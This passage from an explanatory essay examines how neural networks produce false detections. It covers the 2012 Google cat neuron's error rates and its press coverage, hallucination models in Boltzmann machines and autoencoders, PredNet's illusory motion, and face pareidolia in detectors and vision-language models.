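The published accuracy is consistent with any false-alarm rate from zero to 39%. At 39%, every error was a false alarm, and the unit detected all 10,000 cats but also responded to 7,160 distractors. At zero, every error was a miss, and the unit detected only 2,840 of the cats. A unit with the higher rate would be far more likely to respond to a cloud, even though both would have the same accuracy.

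Some of the false alarms may have been correct detections. The paper describes the distractors only as a random selection from ImageNet, which contains many photographs of cats. If nobody removed those photographs, a unit's response to one of them was counted as an error. Cats are a small part of ImageNet, so this probably changes the total very little.

### From test pictures to ordinary pictures

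Cats made up 35% of the test images but are much rarer among ordinary pictures, where false alarms therefore matter more. The paper gives no figure for cats in the YouTube frames, so suppose they appear in 1% of pictures. Suppose also that the unit missed 25.2% of cats and responded to 25.2% of everything else, which is one of many splits that fit the published accuracy.

Of 10,000 pictures, 100 would then contain a cat, and the unit would respond to about 75 of them. It would also respond to about 2,495 of the 9,900 pictures without a cat, so only about 3% of its responses would be to cats. These figures are illustrative, since both the base rate and the split are assumptions.

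A split with more misses than false alarms is also more likely than an equal one, because the test had almost two distractors for every cat, and a threshold chosen for accuracy therefore tends to avoid false alarms even if it misses more cats. A rough model treats the unit's activations for distractors and for cats as two bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for cats. For the best possible accuracy in this test to be 74.8%, the two averages must be about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The most accurate threshold then gives a hit rate of about 53% and a false-alarm rate of about 13%.

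The table uses the same model to estimate what happens at higher thresholds. It applies each setting to 10,000 pictures, 100 of which show cats.

| Setting | Cats found | False alarms | Share of responses that are cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates of 25.2% | 75 | 2,495 | 3% |
| Most accurate threshold in the model | 53 | 1,330 | 4% |
| Threshold raised until 1% of other pictures pass | 13 | 99 | 11% |
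| Threshold raised until 0.1% of other pictures pass | 3 | 10 | 22% |

Raising the threshold makes each response more likely to be correct, but the unit soon detects hardly any cats. Even at the strictest threshold in the table, most of its responses are wrong. The last two rows depend heavily on the assumption that activations follow bell curves, because they concern the few pictures with extreme activations. Real units may do better or worse than those rows suggest.

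Gale and colleagues measured the same trade-off between false alarms and misses in a network trained with labels. For each unit, they measured what share of the pictures of the right kind it could pick out before the first picture of a wrong kind appeared. The best unit they examined, which responded to monarch butterflies, reached 8%. Eliminating all its false alarms would require a threshold so high that it missed 92% of the monarchs.

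The 2012 test also made the unit's task easier because the researchers resized each picture to fit the area the unit could see, which gave it only one chance per picture to raise a false alarm. Someone searching a large photograph for cats would have to check many positions and sizes. If each check had a 1% false-alarm rate, 100 independent checks would produce at least one false alarm in about 63% of photographs without a cat. Neighbouring checks overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the risk still grows with the number of places checked, and a sky full of clouds has many.

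### The picture of the cat

The researchers computed the blurred cat's face that newspapers printed in 2012. Using a technique called activation maximisation, they searched for the input that would activate the unit most, changing the input step by step while keeping its overall strength fixed. The image therefore does not show a cat that the network detected in a photograph, cloud or texture.

The picture is useful evidence about what the unit responds to most strongly. A cat's face appeared although nobody had told the program what a cat looks like, and this agrees with the test on real photographs. But false alarms depend on how weak a match can be and still pass the threshold, which the picture doesn't show. In the earlier single-unit example, a perfect cat had an activation of 0.95 and a cat-like cloud had 0.25. Activation maximisation would produce a picture of the perfect cat without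 revealing how the unit responds to the cloud.

A recognisable picture can be misleading about a unit's usual behaviour. Gale and colleagues showed volunteers pictures computed for units in AlexNet. For one unit, everyone agreed that the pictures contained dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever. Yet the category with the highest average activation was "monitor", so the name "dog unit" would describe the unit's typical inputs badly, even though it fits the ones that activate it most.

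Le and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step search can stop at an input that activates the unit more strongly than any similar input, but less strongly than some other input would. They therefore also looked at the test photographs that activated the unit most strongly. Both methods still examine only the inputs that produce the strongest responses.

### The story in the press

The network was trained to reconstruct pictures, and the researchers searched for cats only afterwards, when they tested its units. Several reports nevertheless described finding cats as the network's goal. Markoff wrote that it "looked for cats", and Clark wrote much the same in the *Wired* story *Google's Artificial Brain Learns to Find Cat Videos*. Scientific American's *YouTube Exposure Means Network Knows Cats* corrected the opposite mistake, made by reports that the researchers had taught the computer to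 recognise cats.

Clark also reports that the network began to recognise cats after being presented with a list of 20,000 items. In the paper, that list comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers added a classifier to the network and trained it on labelled ImageNet pictures. The network then reached 15.8% accuracy on roughly 20,000 categories, compared with a previous best of 9.3%. Markoff rounds this 70% improvement up to a doubling.

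Label-free training accounted for only 2.2 points of that 6.5-percentage-point improvement. When the researchers trained the same network on the labelled pictures from a random start, it reached 13.6%. Someone who read only the news might have credited the whole improvement to label-free training.

Slate's *In Artificial Intelligence Breakthrough, Google Computers Teach Themselves To Spot Cats* described the absence of labels more carefully and said that the network fell far short of human vision, but it mixed up the experiments. It attributed the 82% accuracy on faces to a network that had also had supervised training, although the face unit had needed none. It also gave the network's accuracy on a broad range of features as 16.7%, but the paper reports that figure for an earlier system built by other researchers.

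In Slate's article, Dean said that one of the other concepts the network had learned was "tool-like objects oriented at 30 degrees", which included spatulas and needle-nose pliers. If the researchers had tested the unit for that concept only on spatulas and random distractors, they might have called it a spatula neuron and counted its responses to pliers as false alarms. The cat unit got its name from this kind of test, so it too may respond to a broader range of images that includes cat faces.

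The research team's public statements were accurate about the main finding but left out the error rate. In Google's announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) wrote that one unit had learned to respond strongly to pictures of cats. In the radio interview, Ng went further and said the team had looked for and found a unit that responded strongly only to cats. That can't be right unless the unit missed most of the cats, because it made about 7,160 errors in the test.

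Other writers treated the computed picture as a view into the network's mind. The Mary Sue's *Google Brain Simulation Is Shown The Internet, Can Now Identify Cats* called it the network's "mental picture of a cat". The Technium's *I See Cats* guessed correctly that the picture could not be found on the internet, then described it as what the network "thinks" it "saw". The quotation marks suggest some caution, but "saw" still implies that the network had looked at something and found a cat there, when the picture was a calculation of the input that would most strongly activate the unit.

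### Cats in clouds

There seems to be no first-hand report that Google's network detected cats in clouds. The paper and its appendices describe no test on clouds, random textures or noise, and neither Google's announcement nor Ng's interview mentions one. A web search also found no such report.

One possible source of the confusion is *Brain*, a short history of the project published by X, the Google laboratory where it began. The page combines the 2012 cat network with an image described as neural-network "dreams" drawn out of white noise and an artwork called *Inceptionism: Castles in the Sky with Diamonds*. Inceptionism is a later technique, and its famous 2015 images of animals in clouds came from a network trained with labels. A reader could easily conclude that the cat network had produced all of it. The page also states wrongly that the team fed the network thumbnails of cats, when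 the frames came from randomly chosen videos. Nobody has traced the cloud story to this page, though, and people may have merged the two episodes without reading it.

The missing test matters because a unit's responses to one set of distractors may be a poor guide to its responses to another. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain cells. *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?* (2018) discusses a human brain cell that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters had shown the patient only about 100 pictures, and a later estimate suggested that between 50 and 150 others would also activate the cell. The paper avoided this problem by using a task small enough to test a network on every possible input. Testing every possible photograph is not feasible, so researchers have to choose which ones to test.

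It is hard to predict whether clouds would activate the cat unit more or less often than the ImageNet distractors did. Contrast normalisation would strengthen the clouds' faint shapes, and a cloud with a rounded outline and two points might resemble a cat's face enough to activate the unit. But the distractors probably included dogs, foxes and other furry animals, which look much more like cats than most clouds do. YouTube frames also contain plenty of sky, so the network may have had other units that represented clouds better.

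Anyone who still had the network could run a simple, direct test. They would keep the threshold from the cat test, show the unit photographs of clouds and shuffled versions of the same photographs, as in the wood-grain test, and count the responses to each set. If none of 300 cloud photographs activated the unit, its false-alarm rate on clouds of that kind would be below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If dozens did, that would be the first measurement to support the popular story.

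## Label-free networks that fill in what the input lacks

Nobody seems to have tested the 2012 cat unit on clouds, but researchers have given other label-free networks blank images, random noise and still pictures. Some of these networks produced shapes, photographs or movement that the input did not contain. The most striking results came only after researchers altered the trained network or fed its output back into it many times. None of the experiments was designed to test whether common training patterns produce more false content than rare ones, though several contain clues.

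### A model of Charles Bonnet syndrome

People with Charles Bonnet syndrome have vivid hallucinations of people, animals or whole scenes after losing some or all of their sight, usually through eye disease. They generally realise that what they see isn't real. In *Charles Bonnet Syndrome* (2013), Reichert, Seriès and Storkey used a network trained without labels to show how losing input could lead to such hallucinations. They had described an earlier version of the model in *Hallucinations in Charles Bonnet Syndrome Induced by Homeostasis* (2010).

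The network was a deep Boltzmann machine. It had one layer of visible units, which held the pixels of a picture, and three layers of hidden units above them. Each unit was either on or off. Connections worked in both directions, so a hidden unit could receive input from the layer above as well as the layer below. It switched on with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(weighted input + b))

where b is the unit's bias. Raising b makes the unit more excitable, so that it switches on more often for the same input. The program updated the hidden units at random according to these probabilities, layer by layer, for dozens of rounds.

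In training, each layer learned to generate the activity of the layer below. One network learned from 60,000 pictures of squares and triangles, and another from 60,000 handwritten digits, 6,000 of each. To see what the hidden units represented, the researchers used a copy of the trained network to turn the units' states back into a picture.

When the researchers replaced the input with a blank picture, activity fell and the hidden units' states decoded as blank too. The trained network did not hallucinate merely because its input was missing. The researchers then let every hidden unit adjust its own bias, step by step:

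change in b = η × (p − a)

Here p is the unit's average activity on the training pictures, a is its current average activity, and η sets the speed of the adjustment (0.1 for the shapes). If a unit was on 10% of the time during training and is now on 2% of the time, the rule adds 0.008 to its bias at the next step. The rule imitates homeostasis, in which real neurons adjust their excitability over hours or days to keep their activity steady. It doesn't change the connections between units.

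The decoded pictures stayed blank at first. Then shapes or digits like those in training appeared abruptly, and activity recovered faster. Patients who lose their sight suddenly can have a similar delay before their first hallucination. In the 2010 version, the researchers scored each decoded picture by its similarity to the closest training shape, with 1 for a perfect match. The average score was 0.83 after 40 rounds of updates and 0.88 after 200.

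The rule did not guarantee this result, because each unit only had to recover its own average activity, and a meaningless mixture of active units could have achieved that. The learned connections presumably favoured whole shapes, because units that were active together in training made each other more likely to switch on.

The decoder did not turn every state into a good shape, even though it was a copy of a network trained to generate such shapes. It produced blank pictures before the adjustment and poorly formed ones afterwards, which is evidence that the shapes did not come from the decoder alone. The scores for digits are less certain because they came from a classifier's confidence that a picture showed one of the ten digits, and Reichert and colleagues acknowledge that a person might judge some of the pictures differently.

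Deistler, Yener and colleagues produced a similar effect with touch in *Tactile Hallucinations on Artificial Skin Induced by Homeostasis* (2019). Their Boltzmann machine received input from 18 sensors and learned three patterns, each a triangle of three active sensors. They scored each decoded pattern by its overlap with the closest training pattern. In the better of two designs, the average score was 0.87 when the network received a training pattern and 0.50 when it received nothing. After the units adjusted their excitability, the score with no input rose to 0.72.

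A single active sensor from one of the triangles would score 0.50, so the network's starting score of 0.50 is lower than it sounds. An empty pattern would score zero, though, so the network represented something even before the adjustment. Because the network had only three patterns to learn, the experiment confirms the mechanism but shows little about how it would work with photographs.

### What happens without extra excitability

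The machine's hallucinations of shapes and digits depended on the change in excitability, whether the input was blank or a black picture with 10% of its pixels turned white at random. The units needed less adjustment to produce hallucinations with the noisy pictures than with blank input, but noise alone was not enough.

In another experiment, the network came to represent objects that were absent from the input even though the researchers showed it the same training picture throughout the adjustment. At first the hidden units represented the picture correctly. The units for that picture then became less excitable and the others more so, until the network represented other objects, some of which had no parts in common with the real picture. When the researchers modestly strengthened the signals from below, the hidden units represented the real picture again.

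When the researchers erased part of a shape or digit, the network's hidden layers, especially the higher ones, represented some of the missing outline without any reported change in excitability. Strengthening the signals from above increased this completion, and strengthening those from below reduced it.

Of these results, completion is the most like detecting a cat in a cloud, because the input contains part of a learned pattern and the network fills in more of it. But the researchers made the incomplete pictures by damaging real examples, so the completed outline was usually right. They did not report testing lookalikes, such as showing a circle to a network that had learned only squares and triangles.

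Adjusting the units' excitability could also be useful. In the 2010 version, the researchers turned off each pixel of the training pictures with 65% probability, which reduced the average match between the decoded picture and the original from 0.98 to 0.46. After the units had adjusted to the damaged pictures, the match recovered to about 0.9. The same rule restored real shapes from poor input and produced false ones from blank input. This supports the view that false detections can be a side effect of sensitivity, although the two effects came from separate runs of the adjustment.

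### Common shapes or any learned shape?

The digits were equally common in training, so the experiment cannot show whether frequency mattered. But the adjustment rule makes frequency matter in principle, because a unit stops adjusting when its activity matches its training average. A unit for a common shape should therefore end up active more often than a unit for a rare one.

The hallucinations did not simply follow the training frequencies. In the 2010 version, squares were the least common hallucination, although they were not scarce in the pictures the original networks generated freely. In the 2013 version, large shapes appeared more often than small ones. Reichert and colleagues suggest that large shapes activate more units and so do more to restore the usual level of activity.

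The size of the missing area also mattered. When the researchers erased only a strip nine pixels wide at the right-hand edge, most of the hallucinations were squares, because the triangles were too wide to fit. It seems that the network could hallucinate any shape it had learned, and that which one appeared depended more on the gap in the input than on the shape's frequency.

In one experiment, the researchers continued to train the network on blank or noisy pictures instead of adjusting only its biases. The network learned to represent those pictures and lost its ability to hallucinate. The false content therefore depended on what the network had learned, but the experiment doesn't show that the network needed to have seen one shape more often than another to produce it.

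### Stable states that nobody stored

Boltzmann machines grew out of a simpler memory model, the Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982. As in a Boltzmann machine, its units influence one another in both directions, but it recalls patterns without randomness. In one common version, each unit is either +1 or −1. The weight between two units is positive if they usually have the same value in the stored patterns and negative if they usually differ. To recall a pattern, the program repeatedly sets each unit to the sign of its weighted input until no unit changes.

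The final state is a minimum of the network's energy, a quantity that no update can increase. Ideally, every minimum would be a stored pattern, so that a damaged pattern would settle back into the original. But the network also has stable states that nobody stored, called spurious states.

Three patterns are enough to produce one. Suppose that they are random and unrelated, and build a blend in which each unit takes the value it has in at least two of them. The blend then matches each pattern on about three-quarters of the units. If the program stored the patterns n₁, n₂ and n₃ times, the weighted input to a unit is roughly proportional to

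n₁x₁ + n₂x₂ + n₃x₃

where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are that unit's values in the three patterns. When the program has stored them equally often, the sign of this sum is the majority value. Every unit therefore stays as it is, and the blend is stable although it is not one of the stored patterns.

In this model, an ambiguous blend turns into one of its patterns if that pattern was stored often enough. If the program stored pattern 1 more often than the other two combined, the sum always has the sign of x₁, and the blend turns into pattern 1. The calculation applies only to large networks with unrelated patterns, though, and photographs of cats and dogs have a lot in common.

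### Autoencoders that turn noise into photographs

Reichert and colleagues thought that standard autoencoders could model illusions but not hallucinations, because these networks need an input to reconstruct. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) found in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory* that some autoencoders can recover complete training pictures from noise when each output becomes the next input.

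Researchers trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 small photographs until it reproduced them almost perfectly. The network was large enough to memorise the pictures, and the training objective had no sparsity penalty. Each photograph became an attractor, meaning that a slightly altered copy moved back to the original when the network's output was repeatedly fed back in. The researchers confirmed this for all 500 by calculating how the network would respond to small changes.

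The mathematics is easiest to follow for a network that has learned a single picture x, scaled to length one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues work out an example with two hidden units and specially chosen starting weights. If c is the match between an input and x, calculated as in the earlier cat example, their solution gives the output

x × 1.394 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.929c))

An input with no match to the training picture has c = 0 and comes out as that picture at 70% strength. Feeding each output back in gives 92%, then 98%, then 99%. Once the output is close to full strength, each pass reduces the remaining error to about 26% of its previous size. The network has learned only x and can output only copies of it, so it always turns a cloud into x.

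When the network is trained on 500 pictures, the final picture depends on the starting image. The researchers started from 40,000 unfamiliar photographs and 20,000 images of random noise, and every final picture was one of the 500. Some damaged training pictures led to a different training photograph with similar content. In other autoencoders, the researchers did find spurious attractors, which are stable final pictures that were not in the training set. The absence of blends in the main experiment is therefore not a general rule.

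This is strong evidence that a network can turn an unrelated input into something it learned without labels, but doing so took repeated passes. In a network trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, a single pass could return an unfamiliar digit largely unchanged, and only further passes turned it into a training example. A unit that responds once to a cloud, as in the popular story about the 2012 cat neuron, doesn't go through this process. Diffusion models also apply a network repeatedly to noise, but they are trained to remove it.

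The pictures also have to be few enough to memorise. Google's 10 million video frames contained about 1.2 trillion numbers, more than a thousand for each of the network's billion weights. That network is very unlikely to have stored every frame the way Radhakrishnan and colleagues' autoencoder stored its training pictures.

All 500 photographs counted equally in training, so a picture did not have to appear more often than the others to become an attractor. Showing one of them twice as often would probably make little difference once the network reproduced every picture almost perfectly. Including many different pictures of the same kind might matter more. If 100 of the 500 photographs showed cats, and each photograph attracted a similar share of the noise images, about a fifth of the noise images would turn into pictures of cats. The researchers did not test this.

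The researchers also trained networks to turn each picture in a sequence into the next one. One network learned 389 frames of the Disney film *Steamboat Willie*. When the researchers gave it random noise and repeatedly fed its output back in, it produced the film's frames in order.

### Predicted motion in still pictures

PredNet also learns by predicting the next frame, but it trains on hours of ordinary video and does not memorise it. Each layer predicts its own input and passes only the prediction error to the next layer. This design follows predictive coding, a theory that the brain constantly predicts sensory input and uses the errors to improve its predictions.

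In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction* (2018), Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues trained PredNet on about five hours of video from cameras that visitors wore on their caps at Disney World. They then tested it on Kitaoka's "rotating snakes", still pictures of coloured rings that appear to turn. The network received the same picture 20 times in a row and predicted the frames that would follow. A separate program measured any movement between those predicted frames.

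After training on about 400,000 frames or more, the network predicted that the rings would turn in the direction people see. It did not predict rotation in similar pictures that look still to people. In a picture with four rings, the predicted movement averaged 0.081 pixels between two frames, compared with 0.013 pixels in the matching control picture. The difference was consistent but tiny, and the researchers enlarged the movement 180 times to illustrate it.

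They also noted that people do not usually see a ring turn while attending to it, whereas the network predicted movement in all four rings at once. In the same group's follow-up, *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images*, Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues (2022) report that their networks clearly separated motion illusions from other pictures in a set of 1,500.

The original training video showed each frame twice in a row, according to the download page for the trained networks, *Sample Weight Models for Predictive Coding Deep Neural Network*. This fault does not seem to have caused the illusion, because Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023), in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks*, reproduced the effect with a network trained on a corrected version.

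Their other tests were less favourable. The corrected network predicted no rotation in a grey version of the snakes, although people see that version turn too. Its predictions for smooth gradients seemed to depend on contrast, while human perception of motion in gradients depends mainly on brightness. Kirubeswaran and Storrs also found no simple delays in the responses of the network's units to some parts of the pattern relative to others. Recordings from real neurons had suggested such delays as a cause of the illusion.

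Kirubeswaran and Storrs then trained ten more PredNets with the same design and video but different random starting weights. The networks varied widely in whether they predicted motion in the snakes, and none predicted it in the grey version. Training another ten networks on grey video did not produce the grey illusion either. They conclude that predictive coding does not reliably produce illusory motion like that people see. The variation between networks also shows why a single trained network, including the one with the 2012 cat neuron, is weak evidence about a type of training.

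The rotating snakes illusion may not require learning. Bach and Atala-Gérard (2020), in *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity*, predicted it with a model made of standard motion detectors whose responses level off when the signal is strong. The model has no adjustable settings, so it needs no training. It also predicts the weak reverse motion that people see at certain shades of grey.

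How often something appeared in the training video cannot fully explain PredNet's predictions, because all ten retrained networks had the same video and still disagreed. A general tendency to predict motion, learned from constantly moving cameras, cannot fully explain them either, because it would have produced similar motion in the control pictures.

Watanabe and colleagues mirrored the training video to investigate a difference in how the network predicted real motion. The network predicted stronger rotation for a propeller turning anticlockwise than for one turning clockwise. If the video had caused this by containing more motion in one direction, training on the mirrored version should have reversed the difference, but it stayed the same. The difference did reverse when they mirrored the pictures of the propeller, so they attributed it to the propeller's slightly asymmetrical shape. To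 test whether frequency affects the snakes illusion, researchers would need to train groups of PredNets on videos with different amounts of motion, using several random starts for each video.

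## Which textures and objects set off a face detector

Researchers have studied false faces more closely than false cats, mostly in networks trained with labels. Their work helps explain why some textures seem to contain faces and most do not. It also shows how easily researchers can mistake the answer a model usually gives for a response to something face-like. In the only experiment below that used networks trained purely without labels, researchers fed them noise but did not look for faces.

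### Matching a random image to a template

Hamilton and colleagues built two mathematical models to explain why people don't see faces in every textured surface. Their template model treats a random image as a sum of fixed patterns, called modes. Some modes are broad shifts from light to dark, and others are fine ripples. Each mode has a random weight, drawn from a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ. A face is one particular set of weights. If the face needs weight a for some mode, the detector compares the random weight with a and allows a difference of about γ.

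Suppose that an exact match always passes, and that the chance of passing falls along a bell curve as the difference grows. On average, the mode then passes with probability

(γ ÷ √(γ² + σ²)) × e^(−a² ÷ (2(γ² + σ²)))

(The paper uses a probability density, which differs from the probability here by a constant factor for each mode.) With a at 1 and γ at 0.5, the probability is 14% when σ is zero, because a mode that is always absent is a poor match. It peaks at 30% when σ is 0.87 and falls to 5% when σ is 10. The peak is at σ² = a² − γ², where the random weights are usually about as large as the face requires.

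An image has to pass on every mode to count as a face, so the model multiplies these probabilities. Faces need little of the finest ripples, and where a is zero, any randomness makes a match less likely. With γ at 0.5 and σ at 1, one such mode passes 45% of the time, but ten such modes all pass only about 0.03% of the time. An image made only of broad modes can't form eyes or a mouth, while strong fine modes nearly always spoil any face the others produce. The images most likely to pass as faces lie between these extremes. The model also predicts that accidental faces will resemble real ones in coarse structure but not in fine detail.

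### Counting eyes, noses and mouths

The feature model replaces the template with a list of parts. A face has four regions, one each for the left eye, the right eye, the nose and the mouth. Each region must contain exactly one feature of the right type and none of the other three types. Features fall at random, so the number of each type in a region follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ.

A region contains exactly one feature of the right type with probability λe^(−λ). It contains none of a given wrong type with probability e^(−λ), and none of all three wrong types with probability e^(−3λ). The region is therefore correct with probability λe^(−4λ), and all four regions are correct with probability

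λ⁴e^(−16λ)

For a face with M parts, the same steps give λ^M × e^(−M²λ). (The general formula printed in the paper lacks a factor of e^(−λ) for each region, but its formula for four parts is right.)

The logarithm of the probability is 4 ln λ − 16λ. Its slope, 4/λ − 16, is zero when λ is 1/4, so the probability peaks there, at about 7 in 100,000. Each region then contains one feature on average, counting all four types. The probability falls to about 3 in a million at a λ of 0.05 and about 1 in 9 million at a λ of 1. Sparse textures seldom contain all four parts, while busy ones easily contain them but also have extra parts in the wrong places, such as a nose where an eye should be.

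Even the best texture rarely produces a face at any one position, but a detector checks many positions in each image. If it checked 1,000 independent positions, it would find at least one face in about 7% of images at the best λ, 0.3% at λ = 0.05 and 0.01% at λ = 1.

These probabilities depend heavily on what counts as a face. If the detector doesn't need a nose, the peak rises to about 184 in 100,000, about 26 times higher. The model also treats left and right eyes as different types, though one dark spot could serve as either. Counting them as one type changes the formula to λ⁴e^(−12λ), which peaks at about 23 in 100,000 when λ is 1/3. Both changes also shift the value of λ at which the peak occurs.

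Neither model includes how often faces appeared in the detector's training data. Training could matter indirectly, by changing how large a difference the detector tolerates or how many parts it requires.

### Faces in filtered noise

To test for the predicted peak, Hamilton and colleagues generated random noise and filtered out most of the detail finer than a chosen level. They used nine filter widths, each double the last, with wider filters letting through finer detail. Fourteen people looked at 90 of these images three times each and reported how many faces they saw, from zero to nine. On average, they reported the most faces at a width of 16 and fewer in coarser and finer noise. Every participant's peak was at or near that width, including that of one who had trouble recognising people's faces.

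The participants still spent time on the finest noise, and their response times fell less steeply than their counts, which suggests they hadn't simply given up on it. Human eyes are less sensitive to very fine detail, which could produce a similar decline. The researchers showed two more people the images at half the size, which changes how fine the detail appears, and got much the same curve. That makes eyesight a less likely explanation, though a test of two people can't rule it out.

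The instructions told participants that there were no correct answers and that they should count anything that felt like a face. Their counts therefore depend partly on how willing they were to report a face. But if that willingness stayed constant, it wouldn't explain why the count rose and then fell as the noise became finer.

The researchers then gave 5,000 such images to face detectors and counted every detection with a confidence above 10%, a low threshold. These detectors also found the most faces at medium complexity, as did the Viola-Jones detector, a much older program that compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles. The peak therefore doesn't require a deep network, and may occur with many methods that match an arrangement of parts.

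Unfiltered noise is a weak test of a cat unit because it has as much fine detail as coarse, which makes it one of the textures less likely to cause a false detection. A unit that doesn't respond to it might still respond to smoother noise, or to clouds, whose strongest variation is usually coarse.

### Objects with faces

Noise resembles faces only by accident. For stronger likenesses, Hamilton and colleagues collected about 5,000 web pictures of face-like objects, a dataset they call Faces in Things. They searched a large collection for phrases such as "accidental faces". One annotator then removed pictures of real people and animals, drew a box around each illusory face and described it.

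The annotator judged only 47% of the faces to be accidental. Some of the others may have been designed to look like faces, like the cartoon cat rather than the cloud. The search also favoured striking examples. A detector's response rate on this dataset therefore measures how often it responds to strong likenesses, not how often it would raise a false alarm on ordinary objects.

The researchers tested two versions of RetinaFace, a leading face detector trained on pictures in which people had marked human faces. One version was built on MobileNet and the other on ResNet50, both standard networks. The researchers measured average precision, a score from 0 to 100% that is high when a detector finds most of the marked faces and ranks them above its mistakes. They also trained each version further, after replacing 90% of its training pictures with a new kind.

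| Further training | MobileNet version | ResNet50 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.9% | 2.8% |
| Human faces, as a control | 9.8% | 3.6% |
| Animal faces | 16.7% | 15.4% |
| Illusory faces | 33.9% | 27.1% |
| Animal and illusory faces | 36.4% | 31.7% |

The ordinary detectors found few of the illusory faces. Training on the faces of 334 animal species helped more than any of the image distortions tested, such as blur, noise and fog. The paper describes the gain as a rough doubling that closes about half the gap between training on human faces and training on illusory ones. But in its table, the MobileNet version improved 1.7-fold and closed 29% of the gap, while the ResNet50 version improved more than fourfold and closed 50%.

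Hamilton and colleagues think the gain supports the idea that pareidolia comes partly from a need to spot animals. A simpler explanation is that animal faces vary a great deal, and any equally varied set of faces, such as masks or drawings, might have broadened the detector as much. The researchers did not test such a set.

The gain also depended on labels. People had marked each animal's face, and the detector was trained to find all of these faces. A network trained without labels has no instruction to group a frog's face with a person's, so it might develop one broad unit for both, or separate units.

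### Which training tasks resemble human pareidolia

Gupta and Dobs (2025), in *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, changed the training task instead of adding a new kind of face. They compared five networks of the same design, trained with labels on different combinations of two picture sets, one showing 1,714 people and the other 423 kinds of object:

- one network learned to name both the people and the objects
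- one learned only the people
- one learned only the objects
- one learned the objects but had a single label, "face", for all the people
- one learned the people but had a single label, "object", for all the objects

The researchers compared the networks with brain recordings that Wardle and colleagues had made of volunteers looking at illusory faces, matched objects and real faces. For each pair of the 96 pictures, they measured how much the brain's responses differed and how much each network's responses differed, then correlated the two sets of differences. The correlation peaked at 0.13 or 0.14 for the three networks that had learned to tell kinds of object apart, and at 0.07 or 0.08 for the other two. Learning to identify people did not improve the match, contrary to what they had expected.

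In the networks that had learned to recognize kinds of objects, later layers represented illusory faces more like real ones than earlier layers did. In the two networks that had not, this resemblance was weak in the early layers and faded in later ones. Representing how a bell pepper resembles a face does little to help a network that only has to tell people apart.

Gupta and Dobs also covered small areas of each illusory face to see which ones affected a network's choice between "face" and "object". In the network trained to name both people and objects, 72% of the eye area supported "face". In the other four networks, 42% to 52% did, and the eyes supported "object" about as much or more. They conclude that only the combined training made a network rely on face-like features as people do. That holds for eyes but is too strong for features in general, because three of the other networks relied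 on the mouth nearly as much as the combined network did.

The conclusion is based on one network for each task and 32 illusory faces. When the researchers equalised brightness and similar simple properties across the pictures, illusory faces resembled real ones much less in every network. Some of what looked like pareidolia may therefore have been a response to lighting and contrast.

The network that learned only objects is the most relevant to training without labels. It learned to represent illusory faces somewhat like real ones without a label for faces, although many of its object pictures happened to include them. But it did have labels for 423 other things, and Gupta and Dobs leave unsupervised and self-supervised networks to future work.

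### Answering "human" when the face has gone

Chen and colleagues used Faces in Things to test what a model's output depends on. RetinaFace detected a face in 51 of 4,522 face-like regions, or 1.1%. The rate was 2.5% for regions annotated as human-like and 0.7% for the rest. YOLOv8, a general object detector, detected a person in about 9% of regions. In a smaller comparison, it detected people just as often in background crops from the same photographs, so its detections probably had nothing to do with the illusory faces.

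The researchers then used six other models to sort each region into five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. Three were vision-language models (LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM). Two were versions of CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text. The sixth, ViT-B/16, used no text and assigned each region to the category whose annotated examples it most resembled.

The annotations described 3,408 regions as something other than human. LLaVA-1.5 labelled 56% of them human, Qwen2-VL 51% and the larger CLIP model 45%. These figures could mean that all three models detect human faces in objects. To check, the researchers took 400 of the regions and made three controls for each: a background crop from the same photograph, the region cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, and a patch of the region's average colour. The table gives the percentage that each model labelled human.

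| Model | Face-like region | Background | Shuffled tiles | Plain colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0 | 12.2 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 | 100.0 |
| SmolVLM | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Smaller CLIP | 18.8 | 28.2 | 86.0 | 31.0 |
| Larger CLIP | 43.8 | 50.5 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 5.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |

LLaVA-1.5 responded to the arrangement of the face, because its rate fell sharply when the arrangement was gone. SmolVLM did too, although it answered "human" for only 19 of the 400 regions, compared with one of the shuffled versions. Qwen2-VL's rate in the first column is close to LLaVA-1.5's, but its answers did not depend on the face. Removing the face nearly doubled the larger CLIP model's rate. Strongly blurring the regions had a similar effect, so the edges of the tiles did not cause the increase.

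The wording of the question affected the answers as much as the picture did. The figures above come from a version that described each category as a kind of face, such as "a human face". When the question gave only the category names, LLaVA-1.5 labelled 11% of the face-like regions and 12% of the plain patches of colour as human. When the question mentioned that the picture might contain a face-like pattern and widened "human" to include human-like patterns, it labelled 96% of the regions and every plain patch as human. The broader definition could justify a higher rate for the face-like regions, but not for the plain patches.

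CLIP's results depended on the alternative texts it was given. It picks whichever text matches the picture best, and a picture can't match "none of the above" very well. When the researchers used several texts for each category and described "other" with phrases such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face", the larger CLIP model's rate fell from 87% to zero for plain patches and from 87% to 20% for shuffled regions. Similarly, the cat unit in the earlier calculation responded to a cloud only because no other unit matched it better.

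Chen and colleagues think the tendency to answer "human" comes from text. In captions, the word "face" usually means a person's face, and both CLIP models place the phrase "a face" closer to "a human face" than to the other categories. ViT-B/16, which does not use text, did not show this tendency. This fits their explanation, but ViT-B/16 also used a different rule to choose its answers and had annotated examples of illusory faces for comparison, so the absence of text may not be the reason.

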